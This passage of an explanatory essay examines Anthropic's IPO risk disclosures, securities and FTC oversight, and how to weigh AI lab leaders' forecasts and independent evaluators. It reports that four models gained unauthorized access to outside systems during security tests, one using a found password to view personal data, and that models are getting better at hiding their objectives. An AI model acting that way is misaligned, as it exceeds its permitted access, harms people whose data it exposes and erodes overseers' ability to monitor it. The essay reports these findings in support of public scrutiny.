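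The central passage of Anthropic's filing says that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and officials that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. The passage gives no probability or date, and it makes the danger conditional on inadequate safeguards. Mills and Ortutay both picked out the filing's most alarming warnings, but neither reports a probability of catastrophe elsewhere in it. Nolan took the 10 to 25% figure from Amodei's public statements.

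The passage is much milder than Hubinger's public warning in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot". Readers learn that people inside Anthropic are worried, but because of the passive voice they can't tell whether this means a few researchers or the chief executive.

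Anthropic was more concrete in other passages, disclosing that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, according to Mills. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also told investors that models are getting better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

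Anthropic also warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The warning concerns the size of the harm and gives no probability. It still matters to shareholders, because the company would have to bear losses that insurers couldn't.

The listed risks include Amodei's reputation, as Nolan reports, and the company's views. Anthropic cautioned that its positions on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. For example, the Pentagon had recently designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A warning from Amodei can therefore be a business risk whether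 or not it is accurate.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

| Company | Status of its prospectus | Pages on risk | Warning about human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public since October 26, 2026 | 93 of 335 | "Existential risks to humanity", with no probability |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Public; sold shares in June 2026 | About 38 of 277 | None reported |
| OpenAI | Confidential draft filed in June 2026 | Not public | Not public |

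About 14% of the pages in SpaceX's filing covered risk, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). That is half of Anthropic's 28%, even though SpaceX also had to explain the dangers of launching rockets. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to give such extreme warnings of existential risk. If that is right, SpaceX gave no comparable warning, although Musk had publicly put the chance of annihilation at 20%.

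SpaceX also took a different tone, describing the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its Grok chatbot as giving users "greater flexibility and control" (Gadinis, 2026). Stavros Gadinis, who teaches corporate law at Berkeley, attributes the contrast to how the companies earn money. xAI relies heavily on advertising, so it benefits when people spend longer with a less restrained chatbot. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses such as banks and drugmakers, which pay for predictability. A long list of risks suits Anthropic's business better, so its length is poor evidence that Anthropic's leaders are more worried than Musk is.

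Outsiders cannot yet make the same comparison for OpenAI, because its draft filing is still confidential. A company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, and Anthropic published its own exactly 15 days before. OpenAI has postponed its offering, so its draft may stay confidential well into 2027.

### A shield against lawsuits

The law firm White & Case tells companies in *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* that good risk factors play "a crucial role" in defending against accusations of fraud. Atkins recalled that the SEC expected two or three pages when it extended the risk factor requirement to annual reports in 2005, according to Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). Companies have an incentive to list more risks, because omitting one can lead to a lawsuit and adding a page costs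 almost nothing.

This protection may not cover a company that warns of a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this, and in November 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the question, as Bracewell's *Triggers and Risks* (2025) explains. Companies now have a strong reason not to describe past events as mere possibilities. Anthropic said its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which is the kind of wording one would expect after that case.

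Legal protection would be useless to a company if AI caused human extinction. Months before the filing, the securities lawyer Meredith Ervine asked who could sue in that case (Ervine, 2026, *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator’s ‘Judgment Day’?*). But she also thought it would be strange for a company to promise that AI could transform the world for the better without mentioning that AI could end the world. The warning could also help Anthropic after a disaster that courts and shareholders survived.

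### What investors learn

Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that clear disclosure of risks is one of the strengths of US markets. The prospectus contains facts that investors couldn't get from a p(doom), most importantly the incidents it discloses. It also shows what the company says when its directors are legally responsible for its statements. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors can weigh that plan against Amodei's calls for slower development.

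Reuters saw a draft in September and found no figure in it for Anthropic's spending on safety research. The company had separately said that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July. Investors would learn more about its priorities from regular figures like that than from another paragraph on existential risk.

Gadinis credits Anthropic with writing its own safety rules and explaining its decisions, but thinks it remains weakest at monitoring and reporting its failures. In corporate scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew of the trouble long before outsiders did. Anthropic has told investors that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude does more of the work, so it may fail to disclose some failures because it hasn't noticed them.

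Securities law also leaves out much of what the public would want to know, because harm to other people counts only once it reaches shareholders. Anthropic, for example, warned that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its own business. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposes a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes building on the existing system instead, with more detailed and comparable reports on how AI affects companies' operations, customers and results. This would be easier to adopt because courts already understand materiality, but it would miss harms that never cost a company money.

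A rule that Atkins has suggested could leave investors with less information. It would protect companies that don't disclose the effects of widely publicized events likely to affect most companies. Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, objects in *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain and Are Certainly Troubling* that this would judge materiality from the company's point of view. The risk of an AI catastrophe is widely publicized, and a catastrophe would affect almost every company, so a broadly written rule might let the next AI company say nothing about it.

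### Making the danger ordinary

A warning about the end of humanity may seem more routine when it appears among warnings about staff turnover and data center leases. Ervine found that earlier filings by other companies had already presented AI's effects on society as a risk of "reputational harm". She joked that this meant shareholders could lose their investment if customers or investors thought a company's AI might destroy humanity.

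There is no good evidence yet that this has made anyone less concerned. In the short run, Anthropic's filing raised concern, because journalists treated the passage as astonishing and put it in headlines. Concern may fall later if other AI companies copy the wording, as companies often do with risk factors. If every AI prospectus contained the same paragraph, investors would learn very little from it, and a company that discovered a new danger would find it harder to make its warning stand out.

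### Exaggerated claims and the trade commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

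A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC had not accused either company of deception. To show deception, it would need a claim or omission that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but it would not have to prove intent. The FTC could more easily challenge a promise that safeguards block a certain kind of misuse than a chief executive's p(doom). Investigators can compare the promise with test results and incident reports, whereas p(doom) describes the future of a whole technology, and few people choose a chatbot on that basis.

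Regulators' earlier AI cases mostly concerned claims about what a product did at the time. In March 2024 two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about using AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers were doing it by hand. The FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. It also accused Workado of claiming 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, when independent tests had found 53%.

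In each case, investigators could compare the claim with what the company had built or tested. A forecast can't be checked this way when it is made, so its legality depends mainly on whether the speaker believed it and had the basis they implied. Amodei's 90% prediction about code was a forecast, and he broke no rule by being wrong if he believed it. His later claim that it had come true within Anthropic described the present, as does the prospectus's figure for Claude's share of the company's code. If that figure were wrong in a way that mattered to investors, buyers who lost money could sue without proving that anyone had lied.

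## How much weight should a new statement get?

Suppose a lab leader tells an interviewer that there is a 30% chance AI "ends in disaster". Nobody can check the figure yet, and the leader has money and a reputation at stake. A listener can still work out in five steps how far to move their own estimate.

1. Restate the claim with a definite event, a deadline and any condition it depends on.
2. Ask what the speaker can see that other people can't.
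3. Ask what the speaker would probably have said if the claim were false.
4. Combine the answer with estimates from people outside the company.
5. Decide what the result changes.

Many podcast remarks get no further than the first step, because nobody can tell what event the speaker meant.

### Restating the claim

"Ends in disaster" could mean extinction or a few very bad years. If the interviewer didn't ask which the speaker meant, a listener should take the phrase in its broadest sense, since the speaker hasn't committed to anything narrower.

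The leader may also have meant that the probability is 30% if governments add no new rules, and would put it at 5% if they do. A listener who thinks the two cases are equally likely should record the leader's overall estimate as 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5%, or 17.5%. Amodei believes that the risks depend heavily on the choices people make, so an interviewer could usefully ask him for a figure for each case.

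A dated forecast also needs an agreed way of measuring the result. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, had data on both the resources used and the resulting abilities for only seven systems. A benchmark's scale can also change between versions. According to the audit, a forecast's date may be more precise than its definition of what is being measured.

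### What the speaker can see

Lab leaders see unreleased models, incident logs and training plans. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record ends with the previous generation. A leader's claim about what AI will do next year may therefore rest on evidence no outsider has.

That advantage shrinks as claims get further from the company's own systems, such as claims about how Congress will vote or how many graduates employers will hire. Even technical knowledge has limits. Fisher and Severini argue that expertise in current systems can't settle what AGI would be like, because nobody has built it. A leader's position adds something when the claim could rest on a log or a test result. Outsiders can judge for themselves a claim that could only rest on an argument. An estimate such as a 30% chance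 of disaster probably rests on both evidence of that kind and argument.

### From 3% to 4.4%

The third and fourth steps involve arithmetic. If the leader has explained that "disaster" means human extinction by 2100, a reasonable starting estimate is 3%, the median among AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

The listener then needs a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. In a world heading for extinction, people inside the labs would probably see more signs of danger, and more of them would speak up. But some leaders would warn of extinction in a safe world too, out of temperament or to attract recruits. Suppose this leader had a 60% chance of giving the warning if the world were heading for extinction and a 40% chance if it were safe. The ratio would be 60/40, or 1.5.

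Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. A probability of 3% means odds of 3 to 97, so the new odds are 4.5 to 97, and

4.5 / (4.5 + 97) ≈ 4.4%

The listener hears "30%" and moves from 3% to 4.4%. This small change follows from the assumption that the leader was fairly likely to say this anyway.

The estimate should also change when the leader says nothing. If this leader had a 60% chance of warning in the dangerous world and a 40% chance in the safe one, the chances of saying nothing were 40% and 60%, so silence would lower the estimate from 3% to about 2%. If people raise their estimate after every warning but never lower it when an expected warning fails to appear, their estimate will drift upward whatever the truth is.

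A costly act can justify a higher ratio. Suppose the leader withdraws the company's most profitable model for a year, and was five times as likely to do this in the dangerous world as in the other. The odds become 15 to 97, a probability of about 13%.

Nobody has measured these ratios. The table shows how much the answer depends on them and on the listener's starting estimate. The lowest starting estimate, 0.38%, is the median among the tournament's superforecasters.

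| Starting estimate | Ratio of 1.1 | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.42% | 0.57% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 3% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 13% | 24% |
| 10% | 11% | 14% | 36% | 53% |

A listener who starts from the superforecasters' estimate and then sees a costly act ends at 1.9%, below the specialists' starting estimate, so two people can agree completely about a statement and still disagree about the risk. The starting estimate also must not already reflect the statement. If it comes from a survey whose respondents had read the same interview, adding the interview counts it twice.

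A ratio of 1.1 or less is appropriate for a repeated statement. Amodei has given roughly the same range since 2023, so a listener learns almost nothing new from hearing it again. A first percentage from Altman or a figure of 10% from LeCun would be more informative, because neither would be likely unless something had changed.

The ratio of 5 for a costly act needs more caution than the sum suggests. Giving up money shows that the leader believes the warning of extinction, but the belief could be wrong. Even if the act proved the leader was sincere, a ratio of 5 would be right only if the leader was five times as likely to believe the warning in a dangerous world as in a safe one. Several lab leaders were already worried more than a decade ago, before they could have seen any of today's evidence, and they would probably be worried now in either world.

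The company's reason for acting also matters. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz cautions that circumstances sometimes force its choices in ways that aren't obvious. If a company had little choice about an act, the ratio should be close to 1. The training delay announced in November was voluntary, but Lotz reports that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for caution, but it does little to show that its staff had found a new danger.

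### When several leaders agree

If four leaders gave the same warning independently, and each warning had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be 1.5⁴, or about 5. The estimate would rise from 3% to 13.5%. If three of them were only repeating the first, the ratio would still be 1.5 and the estimate would rise to 4.4%.

Real cases fall in between. One common approximation replaces n witnesses with

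n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

where c is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent witnesses to 1 for copies. With four leaders and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1.6 witnesses, and the estimate rises to about 5.6%. The correlation is another assumption, but even a moderate value removes most of the benefit of numbers.

Lab leaders could make the same mistakes for many reasons. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI, where Amodei also worked. They read the same research and compete for the same investors. Fisher and Severini trace many of the field's expectations to the Singularitarian movement of the 1980s and 1990s, which held that accelerating technology would soon transform human life beyond recognition. They argue that experts who publicly disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether it will be good often share assumptions about how technology develops over the long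 run. If one of those assumptions is wrong, every leader who holds it will be wrong too.

The order of statements also affects how much weight each should get. Musk, Altman and Hassabis had the chance to read Amodei's essay before they supported a slowdown in September. Their support was politically important because it showed they were willing to agree in public, but it was much weaker evidence about the danger than three independent warnings would have been.

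A new statement deserves more weight when the speaker has different evidence and different interests from those who have already spoken. An insurer that refused to cover AI labs after studying their accident records would add information that another chief executive could not. Dissent should be weighed the same way, so anyone who counts the warnings should also count LeCun's disagreement.

### Stretching a date

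A forecast that gives a date can be corrected more directly, using the speaker's past slip ratio. This is the time something took divided by the time the speaker first announced. A product promised in one year that takes three has a slip ratio of 3.

New Space Economy (2026) calculated slip ratios for ten milestones that Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI had reached by June 2026. The median was 2.41, and the middle half ranged from 2.10 to 3.16. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, gave a similar estimate informally, saying that Musk is "always wrong by two or three times", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Goal Timelines Tend To Miss The Mark*.

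Suppose Musk promises in December 2026 that a new system will be ready within a year. Multiplying twelve months by 2.41 gives 29 months, or May 2029. Based on the middle half of past cases, the system would be ready between January 2029 and February 2030. The full range of multipliers, from 0.17 to 4.46, gives dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2031.

The early end of that range depends on one case, xAI's Colossus data center. Its ratio of 0.17 comes from New Space Economy's comparison of the 122-day build with an industry norm of about 24 months, not with a date xAI had announced. Without Colossus, the lowest ratio is 2.04 and the range begins around the end of 2028, almost two years later. Because removing one of the ten cases changes the result this much, the sample can support only a wide range.

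Most of the other cases were rockets and spacecraft, which can explode in tests and need permission to fly. The only software release among the ten, xAI's Grok 3 model, was two months late, but its slip ratio was 2.2 because the company had announced it shortly before the promised date. For short deadlines, a listener should probably add a few months instead of multiplying by a slip ratio.

Slip ratios also leave out events that never happened. New Space Economy excluded Musk's abandoned dates for reaching Mars, because nobody can calculate a delay for them, and treated overdue goals as minimum delays. A stretched date therefore assumes that the event will eventually happen. A larger count by The New York Times, which NDTV summarizes, suggests that this assumption can be generous. The newspaper found 602 business goals with deadlines in Musk's posts and remarks over 15 years. He met 19% on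 time, and was late on or never met another 35%. A further 33% were too vague to judge or had no public update, and the rest were not yet due. Of the goals with a clear outcome, he met about a third on time.

There is far less evidence about other leaders. Amodei's forecast about code allowed six months at most and came true at Anthropic after 14 to 18, a slip ratio of 2.3 to 3. In January 2026 he said AI might be "more capable than everyone" within two years. The same ratio would move that deadline from January 2028 to between September 2030 and January 2032, but those dates rest on one case. OpenAI made the opposite error, since significant discoveries by AI came about two years earlier than it predicted. A fair range for Amodei's claim is from 2027 to well into the 2030s, and his record mainly makes the earliest dates look less likely.

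### Discounting without dismissing

People who distrust AI companies sometimes propose ignoring their leaders' statements. In the arithmetic above, that means using a ratio of exactly 1, which assumes the speaker was equally likely to make the statement whether it was true or false. A financial interest makes that assumption more plausible but doesn't establish it.

In September, two months before Anthropic's share sale, Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up. Skeptics had good reason to suspect a sales pitch, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later supported his claim. Someone who had given his statement half weight would have been better prepared than someone who had given it none.

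Skeptics can also get the direction of the bias wrong. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it had plausibly already passed that figure. If anything, the public version understated the speedup, so a reader who automatically discounted every impressive claim from Anthropic would have ended up further from the truth.

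### What the result changes

**A regulator** should compare the expected harm with the cost of a rule. Suppose a leader gives a 25% chance that an AI system will cause $500 billion of damage within ten years. The regulator suspects exaggeration and cuts the figure tenfold, to 2.5%. The expected harm is still $12.5 billion. Suppose a rule requiring companies to hand over their test results and incident reports would cost them $200 million. If it reduced the risk by only a twentieth, it would prevent about $625 million of expected damage, well over its cost.

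The case for a $50 billion ban, however, depends on the probability. At 25%, the expected harm is $125 billion, so the ban would be worth its cost if it removed most of the risk. At 2.5%, the expected harm is $12.5 billion, so the ban would not be worth its cost even if it removed all the risk. The regulator therefore needs to decide which probability is closer to the truth before imposing the ban. It can demand the evidence before deciding, and the evidence would help it decide.

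**An investor** should ask which revenues, costs or rules the statement changes. Suppose an executive says a product will start making large profits in two years, and the investor multiplies that time by 2.4, to get nearly five years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the delay cuts the present value of those profits by about 24%. The investor doesn't need an opinion on whether superintelligence is near to calculate this.

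A new p(doom) doesn't directly change any of these inputs. It matters if it makes a costly law, a higher insurance bill or a halt in training more likely, and the investor should estimate those separately. The investor should also check whether the news is new. Anthropic's training delay probably wasn't new by the time Amodei announced it.

A researcher should record the exact words, the date, the question that prompted them and any hedge, ideally from a recording, because later reports often change the event being predicted. The researcher should then ask the speaker for a version that can be scored. "Half of entry-level white-collar jobs" might become "by May 2030, US employment of people under 25 in these listed occupations will be at least 50% below its May 2025 level", with a probability attached. If the speaker refuses, the researcher can publish a proposed version, labelled as an interpretation.

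Researchers should also avoid citing the statement as data. They should attribute it by name, as in "Amodei puts the risk at 25%." If they write "Experts estimate the risk at 25%" instead, later writers may mistake one person's judgment for a finding, and its source could be lost after two or three citations.

### Registered forecasts

Listeners would have to guess less if leaders put their forecasts on a public register, each with a probability and a deadline, and somebody else scored them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* calls for "forecast backtesting", which means systematically checking old forecasts against what happened, as one part of a better system for measuring progress. The State of AI Report's graded predictions come close to such a register, but they don't include probabilities. No lab leader had joined one by December 2026.

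If a leader agreed to forecast a question, the Brier score would reward an honest answer. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.24, where lower is better. Saying 90% to sound impressive raises the expected score to 0.33. But a leader might accept a worse score to get a headline.

The easiest way to game a register is to choose the questions. An executive could fill it with near-certainties and save the bold claims for interviews, or forecast the date of a product release they control. Self-grading causes problems even when people act in good faith. The State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centers would spread across the US and sway some of the 2026 elections. It gave itself partial credit because the opposition had spread but the election results were not yet known. A stricter scorer might have left the question open until after the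 elections.

Outsiders could prevent much of this by asking every lab leader the same 20 questions each year and comparing the answers with a public forecast made on the same day. A leader could refuse to take part, but listeners could take the refusal into account.

### Probabilities in safety documents

A second approach would put numbers into the documents companies already publish about their models' risks. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended that companies define how much risk is too much, in terms of likelihood and severity. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to base decisions on directly, so companies should use these limits to help set thresholds for what a model can do, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds.

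Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why definite thresholds help. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were "low", but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could challenge Anthropic on the threshold because the company had committed to one. The agreement on "low" is harder to interpret, since one reader may take the word to mean 1% and another one in a million.

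In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather see far more evidence published than more checking of existing claims. That is a fair objection to adding numbers alone, because a company that wrote "0.5%" without its reasoning would make its document more precise but give readers little new information.

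Companies could also make a risk look smaller by choosing a short time frame, defining the event narrowly, or assuming that every safeguard works. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe per month, for example, adds up to about 11% over ten years. Companies also control what readers see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 53% for transparency and quoted the framework's caveat that published results "may be redacted or summarized where necessary". Amodei conceded a similar point in September about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

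Anthropic has proposed civil penalties for false statements, according to The Decoder. These would deter companies from inventing test results. They would do less to deter a company from stating a probability that is too low, because a prosecutor would have to show that the company didn't believe it.

### Evaluators with inside access

The proposal that has advanced furthest would let outsiders see what the company sees. Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September, and by mid-October a team from METR was getting access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess. It also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

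The terms of outside review have changed quickly. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the redactions in the public version were justified. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a later review of the August risk report, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. For the November assessment of research speed, METR had much more access and the right to tell readers whenever Anthropic removed something important.

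That assessment took 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff studied internal performance data and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team estimated that the pace had doubled, but some disagreed, and the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. On benchmarks alone, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

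Inside access also helped show which evidence was weaker. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If a lab leader had quoted the same figure in an interview, few listeners could have known how little it meant for the pace of AI progress.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. Readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR would probably have reported a different result if the claim had been false. METR's disagreement over the early warning threshold suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown.

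A company could exploit such a system by hiring the most lenient evaluator, refusing awkward requests or citing secrecy to redact whatever looks bad. Evaluators who depend on continued access may also soften their conclusions without being asked. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed having someone rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that companies can't pick a lenient one. Cotra suggests that evaluators publish their evidence and methods, so that other scientists can judge which evaluators are good.

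Evaluators with access can find out how much code Claude writes or how often its agents break rules, but they can't verify a 25% chance of catastrophe. They could still ask senior staff privately for their own estimates and publish the range, so that outsiders would know whether a chief executive's number was typical of people who had seen the same evidence.
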